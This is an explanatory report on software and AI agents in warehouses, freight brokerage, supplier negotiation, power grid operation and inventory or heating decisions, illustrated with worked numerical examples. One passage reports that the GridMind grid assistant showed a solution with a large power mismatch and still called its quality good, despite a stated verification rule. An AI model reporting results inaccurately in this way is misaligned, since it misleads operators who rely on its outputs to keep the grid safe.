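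Goods ordered today may take up space months from now, so the software also needs to forecast future prices. Liu, Liu and Eisenach (2025), in *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness*, trained a neural network at Amazon to do this. The training penalised stock above the limit, high prices, and forecasts that differed from the price the network later set. The network guided a buying policy that could order at short notice or, at a discount, a long time ahead. The paper compares the network with model predictive control, which finds prices by simulating the coming weeks and so has to forecast everything the buying policy takes as input.

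The test replayed a year of demand for about 80,000 products. A warehouse has only one history of limits, so the researchers generated 100 artificial ones. With no price on space, stock exceeded the limit by 28.9% on average. Prices from model predictive control reduced the excess to 13.3% and lowered the reward by 3.1%, while prices from the network reduced the excess to 3.5% and lowered the reward by 0.3%. With the network's prices, stock was still more than 10% over the limit in about one week in eleven. Many of the artificial limits were tighter than a real warehouse would face, but a price only discourages overfilling, so a warehouse would still need somewhere to put goods that don't fit.

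Amazon's earlier study, *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, found a similar pattern in a replay with 250,000 products, where learned prices reduced the average excess from 31.4% to 2.4%. Both studies tested only storage limits. A limit on arrivals is easier to respect because the software can order nothing, whereas stock falls only when customers buy it.

### Who picks and which box

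Once goods are on the shelves, software assigns pickers to fetch them. Suppose picker X is one minute from the first job and two minutes from the second, while picker Y is two minutes from the first and six from the second. If the software gives the first job to the nearest picker, X, then Y must take the second, and they walk for seven minutes in total. Sending X to the second job and Y to the first cuts the total to four minutes. Matching all the jobs and pickers together avoids such mistakes, but the software must redo the match whenever a new order comes in.

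Packing software chooses a box for each order and the sequence for filling it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which lengthened packing time. The paper gives two reasons. Sometimes the worker has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. In other cases the instructions are too complicated to follow exactly, or the worker doesn't want to. For example, a set of items may fit in a small box only if the worker turns each one to exactly the right angle.

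Researchers tested a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Random assignment makes this strong evidence for the targeted packages, but the percentage of time saved across the whole warehouse would be smaller because they are only part of the total.

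Specifying the larger box from the start isn't always worthwhile, because some workers would have managed with the small one. If the probability that a worker will switch is $q$, a failed attempt at the small box costs $f$, and the larger box costs $b$ more in cardboard and lorry space, the larger box pays when

$$q f > (1-q)\,b$$

At a switching rate of 29.5%, larger boxes are worth using only if a failed attempt costs at least about 2.4 times as much as the extra space. Software that predicts switching more precisely can reserve the larger boxes for packages where a switch is very likely.

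Some companies enforce the software's instructions. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* describes managers who bypassed staffing software because it recommended cuts after a brief slowdown in packages or moved people away from urgent areas. It also quotes an Amazon planning document that calls enforcement the company's "highest-leverage mechanism". The newsletter's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. If the managers did have relevant information that the software lacked, enforcement would prevent their useful corrections as well as their careless ones.

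### Agents that book freight and bargain

Much freight work consists of reading and sending messages, which suits LLM agents. An agent can read an emailed order, copy the weight and destination into the booking system, ask several hauliers for a price and reserve a lorry. C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges transport for other businesses, has published figures on its agents. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025) reports that they had handled more than 3 million tasks. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* quotes an executive who counted over a million price quotes and a million orders. In March C.H. Robinson (2026) said that it had hundreds of agents, which quote a price in 32 seconds, process an order in 90 seconds and make appointments at 42,000 locations.

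These counts come from the company and measure activity. Its evidence of benefit is an analysis of truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026. Shipments whose orders and appointments went through the agents had 11% faster "speed to market" on average and a 7% improvement in on-time pickups. The company describes these as statistical relationships. If the agents received the routine loads and people kept the difficult ones, the agents' shipments would have done better anyway.

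C.H. Robinson (2026) reports using two AI agents to handle missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where one lorry may carry goods from up to 20 businesses. A missed pickup can mean another trip the next day, which delays other freight. One agent phones the carrier to find out what happened, and the other decides what to do next. The company says this automated 95% of the checks, saved over 350 hours of work a day and cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. It also says the agents resolve "hundreds" of shipments a day. If that means 700, they save about half an hour on each.

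Smaller companies sell similar software to freight brokers. FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* describes an agent from Chain, a Nevada company, that collects offers by email, negotiates within price limits set by the broker, checks the haulier's credentials and books the load. If the price goes outside the limits, a person takes over. Chain says its customers generally have people handle dangerous or high-value freight, and that it hopes to automate 20% to 40% of routine loads. FreightWaves' *Envoy AI unveils autonomous digital workforce for logistics teams* describes an agent that works through the broker's existing web browser, email and load boards (websites where brokers advertise freight). The evidence for both products comes from the vendors and their customers.

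Companies were using software to negotiate with suppliers before the current language models. Walmart began with a chatbot from Pactum in 2021, inviting 100 small suppliers of goods such as shopping trolleys to a pilot. ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing *Harvard Business Review*, reports that 64% reached an agreement, after 11 days on average, with savings of 1.5% on the spending negotiated. If the suppliers were of similar size, that is about 1% of the spending with all 100. By 2023 Walmart claimed deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and savings of 3%, according to *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech report from Lidovky.cz that draws on Bloomberg.

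The shipping company Maersk uses automated negotiations for $1 billion of spending a year and has saved 7% to 8%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Part of such a saving is money that suppliers lose. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports Pactum's claim that Walmart used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers. A supplier that borrows at 8% and waits another 30 days for £10,000 pays about £66 in extra interest. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. But according to the MIT Sloan article, suppliers bidding for another supplier's business often suspect that buyers invite them only to push down the existing supplier's price.

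### Wrong addresses and binding promises

A freight agent can misunderstand a request and still produce a sensible-looking booking. The Business Times' *C.H. Robinson Debuts Lean AI For Ocean Shipping, Air Freight and Customs*, a paid company announcement, gives the example of a shipment from "Shanghai". The city has two ports, one a longer drive away on a toll route, and their 43 terminals charge different fees. An agent that picks the usual port will be right most of the time, but it should ask the customer whenever the other port would change the price or sailing date enough to matter to them.

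Opening hours and dock times go out of date in the same way, and the error may not show up until a lorry is waiting at the gate, as van 1 was at A. An agent that takes bookings also needs the route planner's information. Suppose a customer offers a good price at 7:55 to move two pallets before nine o'clock. Van 1 has room for one more pallet and van 2 for none, so neither can take the order until it has made a delivery. An agent that checks only the price will accept it. *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (2026) provides a public benchmark for this decision, in which software should accept a load only when the fleet can serve it.

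Once the agent has accepted a deal, the other side starts relying on it. A haulier turns down other work and a supplier starts production, so cancelling the deal doesn't put them back where they were, and contract law determines who pays. The haulier may not know that software made the offer. Chain's chief revenue officer told FreightWaves that hauliers "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with".

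As a safeguard, a company can let the agent negotiate and leave acceptance to a person, as Maersk does, according to MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart skips that step when it negotiates replenishment terms for some frequently purchased, low-margin items. A price limit on each deal caps the loss from a single mistake, but not from a repeated one. An agent that overpays by £50 on each of 100 loads loses £5,000, and if it books them all at once, nobody has time to review the first booking before it makes the last. Also limiting the total the agent may commit in an hour would stop it sooner.

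## Operating power grids

A power grid allows much less time to correct a poor decision than a shop or an office, where stock in the fridge or heat in the walls often gives software hours. Generators have to match customers' electricity use from second to second, and a short circuit can wreck equipment in less than a second. Engineers automated the fastest decisions decades before machine learning, while people kept control of the slower ones.

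### Who acts at each speed

| Time available | What acts | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Protection relays | Disconnect a line that has a short circuit |
| Seconds | Governors and automatic frequency control | Raise or lower the output of running generators |
| Minutes | Dispatch software and control-room staff | Share out demand among generators, relieve overloaded lines |
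| The day before | Scheduling software and planners | Decide which power stations start and which lines can close for repair |

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line. If a branch touches the wire and causes a short circuit, the relay opens the line's breakers without human approval.

The loss of a power station takes a few seconds to do harm. A grid's generators spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe. When one station stops, the others make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down:

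$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the missing power and $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a hypothetical grid stores 120,000 megajoules and loses 1,000 megawatts, its frequency falls by about 0.2 Hz a second. In Britain, relays start to cut off customers at 48.8 Hz. This grid would reach that level in about six seconds if nothing else responded.

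Governors respond first, admitting more steam or water to a turbine as it slows. Steam engines had mechanical governors in the eighteenth century. Then a central program called automatic generation control reads the frequency every few seconds and changes the power stations' setpoints until the frequency returns to normal. According to *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, an overview from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), many parts of the grid already respond to disruptions without immediate human intervention. Most of the newer software works on the two slower layers, where a person has time to read a recommendation.

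### Surviving the loss of any one line

Under the N−1 rule, operators must run a grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any single line, generator or transformer. This limits how much power the lines may carry even when all of them are working.

Electricity doesn't follow a route that someone chooses for it. Between two points it divides among all the available lines, and more of it flows through those with lower reactance, which is a line's opposition to alternating current. For a total flow $P$ on two parallel lines,

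$$f_1 = P\,\frac{x_2}{x_1+x_2}, \qquad f_2 = P\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}$$

Suppose a city uses 300 megawatts and gets it all from a distant power station over two lines. Line 1 has a reactance of 1 and a rating of 220 megawatts, and line 2 has a reactance of 2 and a rating of 250. Line 1 carries 200 megawatts and line 2 carries 100, so both are within their limits. But if line 2 trips, line 1 has to carry all 300, which is 80 over its rating. If line 1 trips, line 2 is 50 over its rating. The city can therefore safely import at most 220 megawatts, and generators on its own side must produce the other 80.

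If distant power costs £40 per megawatt-hour and power from the city's own plant costs £90, this security rule adds £4,000 an hour. Without the rule, the lines could carry 330 megawatts before line 1 reached its rating, so the rule leaves a third of their capacity unused.

After a line trips, the rule applies again to the remaining grid. The city then depends on one line, so operators must prepare for its loss too, by starting more local power plants or arranging which customers they would cut off first. In a real grid, software starts from the state estimate and tests each possible outage every few minutes. A standard 118-bus test network has 186 lines and transformers, so each round of tests requires solving the power flows 186 times.

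### Forecasting and dispatch

Dispatch software chooses the output $g_i$ of each generator to minimise total cost:

$$\min \sum_i c_i\,g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = D, \qquad |f_\ell^{k}(g)| \le F_\ell$$

Here $c_i$ is a generator's cost per megawatt-hour, $D$ is demand, and $f_\ell^{k}$ is the flow on line $\ell$ after outage $k$, which must stay within the line's rating $F_\ell$. For the city, the answer is 220 megawatts from the distant station and 80 from the local plant. Conventional optimisers have solved such problems for decades. Machine learning is mostly used to forecast demand, wind and sun, or to speed up the calculation.

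The schedule for the next day depends heavily on the forecast because some plants take hours to start. Suppose forecasters expect a wind farm near the city to produce the missing 80 megawatts tomorrow. If it produces 30 megawatts less and the local plant is cold, operators may have to cut off customers. If each lost megawatt-hour costs customers £10,000, the shortfall costs them £300,000 an hour. Keeping the plant ready costs perhaps £3,000 an hour, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of such a shortfall is above 1%. A forecast with a small average error may still predict these rare shortfalls poorly.

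Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, tested whether language models can forecast wind power. They gave three models two weeks of readings from turbines with a maximum output of about 1,500 kilowatts, tried three kinds of prompt, and compared the results with those of a GRU, a small neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The table shows the average of two measures of error.

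| Forecast period | Best language model and prompt | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 147 kW | 154 kW |
| 6 hours | 244 kW | 204 kW |
| 48 hours | 241 kW | 316 kW |

These results don't show that language models forecast wind well. A different combination of model and prompt did best at each period, so a user wouldn't have known in advance which one to trust. The simplest prompt gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the lowest error of any language model at three hours and the highest, 1,072 kilowatts, at 48. The best prompt at 48 hours also included wind speeds from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based partly on observations made at the time, so it contained information about the wind that the model had to predict. The GRU's figure at 48 hours is also doubtful, because its published root-mean-square error is smaller than its mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible.

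Faster methods of scheduling power stations are being tested in competitions. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, ran one from November to March using realistic scenarios from the Irish power system (*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026*, 2026). Entrants trained software to imitate the slow calculation that decides which power stations run. EPRI is trying this because engineers now simplify the calculation to save time, which makes the results less accurate.

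### Opening a line to relieve another

Operators can also relieve an overload by switching off a line. Suppose a different city imports 300 megawatts over two lines with the same reactances as before, but line 1 is rated for only 180 megawatts and line 2 for 320. Line 1 carries 200 megawatts and overheats. If the operator opens line 1, all 300 megawatts flow through line 2, and the most the city can import rises from 270 megawatts to 320.

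The drawback is that this city now depends on one line. A real grid has many routes, so an operator can sometimes switch a line off and still meet the N−1 rule, but has to check each time. Switching the line back on isn't always simple either, because the angle between the voltages at its two ends is now three times what it was, and closing a breaker across a large angle can jolt the shafts of nearby generators. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites research on adjusting generators beforehand to reduce that jolt.

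There are too many combinations of lines to check them all. Switching 20 lines on or off gives about a million combinations, and 59 lines give about 580 quadrillion. Engineers at RTE, which runs the French transmission network, thought reinforcement learning might find good combinations, and set up a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors trained on a simulated network because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains, training on the real one isn't possible.

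The first competition lasted six weeks in 2019 and used a power network with 20 lines. Entrants' software had to operate the network for several days in five-minute steps and earned points for keeping spare capacity on the lines. Organisers then tested the entries on ten secret scenarios. Reinforcement learning did best, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The winners first trained a neural network to imitate good decisions and then improved it by trial and error, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

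In 2020 the organisers moved to larger networks, including one with 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that teams from Baidu, Huawei, State Grid of China and the research company Geirina took the top four places in both tracks of a later round in 2020. Baidu and Huawei had little experience of power systems. One winning team was stuck at about 45 points until ten days before the end, when it began to make random changes to its policy and keep those that scored well. Policies became more robust when an opponent attacked the network during training.

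These results show that a learned policy can quickly find useful switching actions in a simulator, and that people who know little about grids can train one. They are weaker evidence about real grids, where the model of the network may be out of date, as it was in Ohio in 2003. More recent work gives the learned model a smaller role. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing model, GridSFM, to rank the lines most worth switching, and uses this ranking to guide a search. If the search checks each candidate against the full power-flow equations, a bad ranking slows the search or makes it miss a good option, but it doesn't produce an unsafe plan.

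### Assistants that call a solver

Language models are bad at calculating power flows on their own. Rojas and colleagues gave three recent models a full description of the 118-bus test network and asked for the flow on every line. Without tools, the models were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 megawatts per line. When the same models could call a conventional solver, the average error fell below 0.003 megawatts because the solver did the calculation.

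They conclude from this that the language model should interpret the request, choose which programs to run and explain the result. A trusted solver should do the arithmetic, and a separate check should determine whether the answer reaches the operator. If the check fails, the system should report the failure instead of an answer.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an assistant from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that works in a similar way. An operator can type a request to solve the 118-bus network, raise demand at one point, and then find the most dangerous outages. One LLM agent handles dispatch and another handles outages. Both call the solver, and each figure in their replies should match the solver's stored results. Jin and colleagues tried six language models, and all of them solved the dispatch problem every time.

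The six models differed when they had to choose the five most critical lines. Five chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, swapped one line for another and reported 165%. Both figures came from the solver, but a model can still choose the wrong solver results to report. Jin and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the figures with. If 165% is right, the other five models missed the worst case. A conventional program could have settled this by testing all 186 outages and sorting them by overload.

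One of the sample conversations also shows a weakness in the check. GridMind reported a solution in which customers used 4,242 megawatts and generators produced 3,868, a gap of 374 megawatts or almost 9%. Generators have to produce slightly more than customers use, to cover losses. The assistant usefully pointed out the gap and suggested possible causes, but it still showed the solution and described its quality as good. The system should have tried again, because the paper's rule requires this for any mismatch larger than about 0.01 megawatts on the usual scale. In Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, Kim says that all numerical results "are verified before they're shared with the user".

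*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests fixes for power grid problems on a copy of the network. A language model proposes actions such as switching lines, using batteries or cutting some customers' supply. A second program applies them to the copy, and a third recalculates the power flows. If the plan makes matters worse, the system restores the copy and starts over. Four of the six language models tested fixed every problem, while the two smallest fixed 63% and 44%. The fastest model took under six seconds on average.

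The largest of these networks had 69 buses, whereas EPRI is designing its own planning assistant for models with 150,000. Zhang and colleagues call Grid-Agent an exploration, not a finished product, and haven't yet compared its plans with those of a conventional optimiser. Grid-Agent checks for voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines and disconnected buses, but not for what would happen after the next fault. It would therefore approve 300 megawatts on the first city's two lines, although losing either one would overload the other. It can also choose where to place batteries, which a control room can't install in an emergency.

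Rojas and colleagues tested a similar repair agent on 39 cases in three networks, and counted a repair only if a fresh run of the solver found no remaining violations. The agent repaired 17 cases, compared with 3 for a language model that had one attempt and no solver. The agent's success rate fell from 62% on the 14-bus network to 46% on the 30-bus and 23% on the 57-bus, partly because it ran out of allowed steps on larger networks. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better. The decline with network size matters more, because real grids have far more than 57 buses.

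### What control rooms use in 2026

Rojas and colleagues distinguish between read tools, which fetch or calculate something, and write tools, which change something by sending a command or submitting a bid. They recommend safeguarding write tools with simulation, fixed rules or human approval. The control room assistants that developers presented in 2026 only read and advise.

| System | Made by | What it does | Status | Authority |
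|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Genie | OATI, with the California ISO | Reviews requests to take equipment out of service, finds procedures, raises alerts | In daily use | Advises; reviewers decide |
| aLLarMa | EPRI | Answers questions about alarms, suggests basic actions | Public demonstration | Advises |
| SEA-IT | National Laboratory of the Rockies | Helps operators interpret alarms | Dashboard; no user named | Advises |

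The California ISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies send it more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service, and another 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that analysts spend a combined 40 hours or so reviewing a day's requests, around three and a half minutes per request. The ISO's new agents review more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, checking models and market effects and comparing each request with past ones. Another agent monitors critical outages and warns of emerging problems. Some of the agents start automatically when an event occurs, but they only analyse and alert.

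Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the system. These figures all measure speed, and he does not say how many dangerous requests the software failed to flag. When someone at the industry panel he describes asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing results with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker if reviewers skim the requests that the software has passed. The California ISO could measure the problem by adding requests with known faults to the nightly batch, then counting how many the software catches and how many of the rest the reviewers catch.

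EPRI's assistant answers questions such as which alarms keep switching on and off. It can run on a utility's own computers with no internet connection, and it keeps operational data separate from the language model. EPRI's slides claim that these safeguards "eliminate hallucinations". They may stop the model from inventing alarms, but it can still misunderstand the question. Khuhro gives the example of an operator asking which outages affect "COI", the California-Oregon Intertie, a major power link. A general chatbot might read this as "certificate of insurance".

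The third tool also runs on local computers. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) lists several obstacles to adoption: confidentiality agreements keep grid data from being used for training, utilities avoid cloud services for security reasons, and rare emergencies may be unlike anything in the software's training data. He also asks whether AI should have to be certified as human operators are. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project that assesses requests to connect to the grid, adds that regulators have to accept the software's help and that someone has to monitor the software itself.

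Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also told the panel about an agent that looks for overloads, checks the available remedies and then reruns the outage analysis on its own recommendation. That last step would catch the plan that Grid-Agent would approve. Anderson warned that language models make up types of data that don't exist, and that stale data could lead an agent to invalid answers and possibly contribute to cascading failures.

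### Batteries, cars and data centres

Smaller equipment connected to the same grid already acts without anyone's approval. A grid battery can measure the frequency itself and follow a fixed line:

$$P = P_{max}\,\frac{50 - f}{0.5}$$

With $P_{max}$ at 50 megawatts, the battery supplies 10 megawatts at 49.9 Hz and its full output at 49.5 Hz, and it charges when the frequency is too high. In the invented grid that lost 1,000 megawatts, twenty such batteries would replace all the missing power by the time the frequency had fallen by half a hertz. If nothing else responded, that would be about two and a half seconds after the loss, while an operator was still looking for the cause.

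Charging an electric car is less urgent. In one of Rojas and colleagues' examples, a driver arrives at 6 pm, leaves at 10 pm and needs 20 kilowatt-hours. Electricity costs 45 cents a kilowatt-hour until 9 pm and 12 cents after that. With a 7-kilowatt charger, charging on arrival costs $9.00, and delaying the last hour of charging until 9 pm reduces that to $6.69. The charger can do this on its own because, at worst, a driver who leaves early has less charge than expected. But if every car in a district waits until 9 pm, they create a new peak in demand.

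In an offline test on 20 past days at one charging site, a language model that called an optimiser produced the same schedules as the optimiser alone. Models that wrote the schedules themselves left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered. The language model with the optimiser took about 30 seconds and the optimiser alone took less than one, so the language model is worth adding only where drivers or site managers make requests in ordinary sentences.

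Data centres also act alone, but grid operators can't rely on their behaviour in the same way. When the supply voltage dips, a data centre's equipment may switch to its own backup power within a fraction of a second, leaving the grid with too much generation. If 1,000 megawatts of data centres did this at once, the frequency of the invented grid would rise as fast as it fell after the loss of the power station. In *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*, the Harvard engineer Xie (2025) told the Texas grid operator ERCOT that the physical swings in data centres' demand and their behaviour in electricity markets are not fully understood. ERCOT was then tracking 189 gigawatts of large loads, up from 56 in September 2024, and about 70% of them were data centres. Companies will not build all of these, but even a fraction would add a lot of demand controlled by software that grid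 operators don't run.

The battery follows a line that its owner can publish and the operator can test, whereas the operator often has to infer a data centre's rule from what happened during the last disturbance.

### How long an operator has

The main argument for letting software switch transmission lines by itself is that people are too slow. How slow they can afford to be depends on how quickly an overloaded line heats up. A wire's heating rises with the square of the power it carries. Suppose line 1 in the first city's example may run 50 °C hotter than the air, reaches that temperature at its 220-megawatt rating, and takes 15 minutes to make about two-thirds of any change in temperature. If the flow rises so that the wire would eventually settle at $T_{end}$ above the air, it reaches the limit after

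$$t = 15 \times \ln\frac{T_{end} - T_{start}}{T_{end} - 50}$$

minutes. If the city ignores the N−1 rule and imports 300 megawatts, line 1 is 41 °C hotter than the air when line 2 trips, and is heading for 93 °C. It passes its limit in less than three minutes. If the city imports 240 megawatts, line 1 starts at 26 °C and is heading for 60 °C, and the operator has about 19 minutes.

In the second case, software that only advises is enough. In the first, an assistant that takes 25 to 93 seconds to analyse outages, as GridMind did, leaves the operator one or two minutes to read its plan, judge it and carry it out. Software that acted alone would gain that time, but so would software that worked out its plans before anything failed. A network with 186 lines and transformers has only 186 possible single outages, so a person can approve a response to each one in advance, and a simple automatic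 device can carry it out.

Approved responses like these could also save money. Suppose a relay starts an 80-megawatt battery in the city the moment either line trips, while the distant station reduces its output by the same amount. The city could then import all 300 megawatts in normal conditions and save £4,000 an hour, or about £35 million over a full year, before paying for the battery.

The scheme has to work almost every time. If a line trips once a year, and a failure of the scheme leads to a regional blackout that costs £1 billion, the scheme saves money only if it fails in less than about 3.5% of trips. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need about 85 independent tests without a failure. They can easily run 85 tests on a relay and a battery with one fixed response. A learned policy or an LLM agent that chooses among millions of actions would need about 85 for each type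 of situation it might meet. Zhang and colleagues describe seven test scenarios in all.

Xie recommends LLM agents as co-pilots for engineers but warns that they tend to make mistakes on long tasks without supervision. Human operators make mistakes too. In Ohio in 2003, they had most of an hour to act and didn't. For now, the evidence favours having the software only recommend switching actions, because nobody has shown that its failure rate comes close to what the example requires, and fixed devices already handle the cases that can't wait.

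Approving plans in advance works less well after several faults. The same network has 186 possible single outages, but 17,205 possible pairs and more than a million sets of three, which is too many for people to review. After the first line trips, an operator needs new plans for the remaining network before the second one trips. The three major lines in Ohio tripped within 36 minutes of each other. An assistant that took a minute or two to recalculate and check its plans could have had them ready well before the last trip, if its model had shown which lines were out.

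## Language models as the decision-maker

A large language model can order stock, choose a heating setpoint or schedule a car's charging without being trained for the job, because the situation and the instructions can be given to it as ordinary text. Grid control rooms use such models only as advisers. Elsewhere, researchers have let them make decisions, mostly in simulations but also in a working office and a few small shops.

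### One decision, step by step

Suppose a language model orders the product from the earlier stock example. The product sells about 20 units a day, takes four days to arrive and has a target of 122 units. An ordinary program first writes out the state of the stock as text, listing 12 units on the shelf, 28 ordered two days ago and 30 ordered nine days ago, followed by recent sales, the date and a product description.

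The program adds the same instructions every day. They state the goal, such as maximizing profit after storage costs, set limits, and specify the form of the answer. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) also explained a standard ordering rule to the model and listed when the model should override it.

A conventional tool then does the arithmetic. With 70 units on hand and on order, the base-stock rule gives an order of 52, as before. In Baek and colleagues' system, a program runs the rule beforehand and includes the result in the text. A model can also call tools itself. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) built a home-energy agent that fetches electricity prices, calls another program to find the cheapest hours, and calls a scheduling program to commit a start time. It reads the result of each call before choosing the next.

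The model now proposes an order of 82 units and gives its reasons. Deliveries take four days, so an order from nine days ago has probably gone missing. Without the 30 units in that order, the total is 40.

Something should check the proposal before the order goes out. A short program can reject a negative quantity, a duplicate or anything above a cap. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, used two checks on a simulated farm. A second model could raise or lower the proposed amount of water or fertiliser but couldn't switch to a different action. A fixed program then confirmed that the farm's rules allowed the amount.

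The last step is memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything it needs tomorrow has to be in tomorrow's text. In the stock example, it writes a note that the 30 units never arrived. Without the note, it would have to rediscover the missing order every morning, and a wrong note would make it repeat the same mistake each day. On the simulated farm, a separate model compared conditions before and after each action. When a dose of potassium raised the amount available to the plants from 0.138 to 1.284 kilograms per hectare, the system used that feedback and chose nitrogen next.

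### Ordering stock with and without a rule

Baek and colleagues built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems, to compare a language model, a classical rule and combinations of the two. They invented the demand in 720 problems, with patterns such as steady sales that suddenly double. The other 600 use 2019 weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M. Orders arrive at once in a third of the problems and after four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive.

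The score is profit divided by what the shop would earn if it sold every unit customers wanted and never held leftover stock. A method that loses money scores 0. The rule is a base-stock rule that caps each order and forecasts from the plain average of all past demand. The model in the table is Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| What sets the order | All problems | Invented demand, reliable delivery | H&M sales, reliable delivery | Orders late or lost |
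|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Rule, using the model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

The overall scores have a margin of error of about 0.02, so the model alone and the rule with the model's estimates are level.

Most of the model's advantage comes from lost orders, which the rule keeps counting as incoming stock. In one H&M problem the rule counted 936 units on order and recommended buying nothing. The model worked out that several shipments were overdue, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210.

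A programmer could fix that weakness without a language model. No delivery in these problems takes more than three periods, so a rule that stopped counting orders after four periods would never discard one that was still going to arrive. The model's instructions also included a hint that orders could disappear and that the rule couldn't detect it. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* accepts new methods, so a patched rule could compete there on the same problems.

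The model's other strength is detecting changes in demand. When invented demand rose steadily, the rule scored 0.626 by itself and 0.791 with the model's estimates. On the H&M products the model could also use general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear. But it also reported changes that hadn't happened. In one problem demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and one period reached 145. A value that high turns up by chance about once in 28 periods. The model recorded a lasting increase and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. When demand was steady, the rule by itself scored higher than any method that used the model.

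The model did worst at keeping track of goods in transit. With steady demand, a four-period delivery time and equal costs for surplus and missing units, the rule scored 0.519 and the model alone scored 0.015. The model also adjusted little to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when the two costs were equal and in 76% when a missing unit cost nineteen times as much, while the rule's share rose from 47% to 60%. A model that behaves this way would overstock goods that must be thrown away at the end of the day, such as sandwiches.

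The evidence for the combination was weaker with two other models. Grok 4.1 Fast also did best when it saw the rule's recommendation, at 0.514, but GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 in every setup. All three were small, cheap models from the second half of 2025, and larger or newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The problems are also easier than a real shop's, because the software always receives the true demand figures, even after the shelf is empty. In a classroom experiment on three of the problems, people who made the final decision with the model's advice did better than the model alone.

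### A heating trial in a working office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama with seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people a day. The trial ran in two periods between 15 January and 8 March. Every two hours from 8:00 to 18:00, GPT-4 received the temperature and setpoint of each area, an estimate of each unit's power use, the weather, the results of its earlier decisions, and people's ratings of their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It then proposed a setpoint between 18 and 26 °C for each unit or switched the unit off. The researchers asked for ten answers and used the most frequent one, and a person checked the settings for safety.

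They compared this with the office's usual winter setting, a constant 23 °C. A third method added a floor plan showing where people were sitting, and another model described the plan in words.

| | Electricity use against constant 23 °C | Discomfort score against constant 23 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Model without floor plan | −47.92% | −26.36% |
| Model with floor plan | −34.97% | −25.93% |

The "up to 47.92%" in the published summary is therefore the average across days for the better of two methods.

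Much of the saving probably came from the choice of baseline. The average outdoor temperature was 8.4 °C, so holding a room at 20 °C instead of 23 °C cuts heat loss by about a fifth without any software. The model often chose 20 °C or less, or turned units off. A timer and a lower fixed setpoint would have been a harder baseline to beat. In the model's favour, people reported more comfort, and the temperature varied less than under the constant setting.

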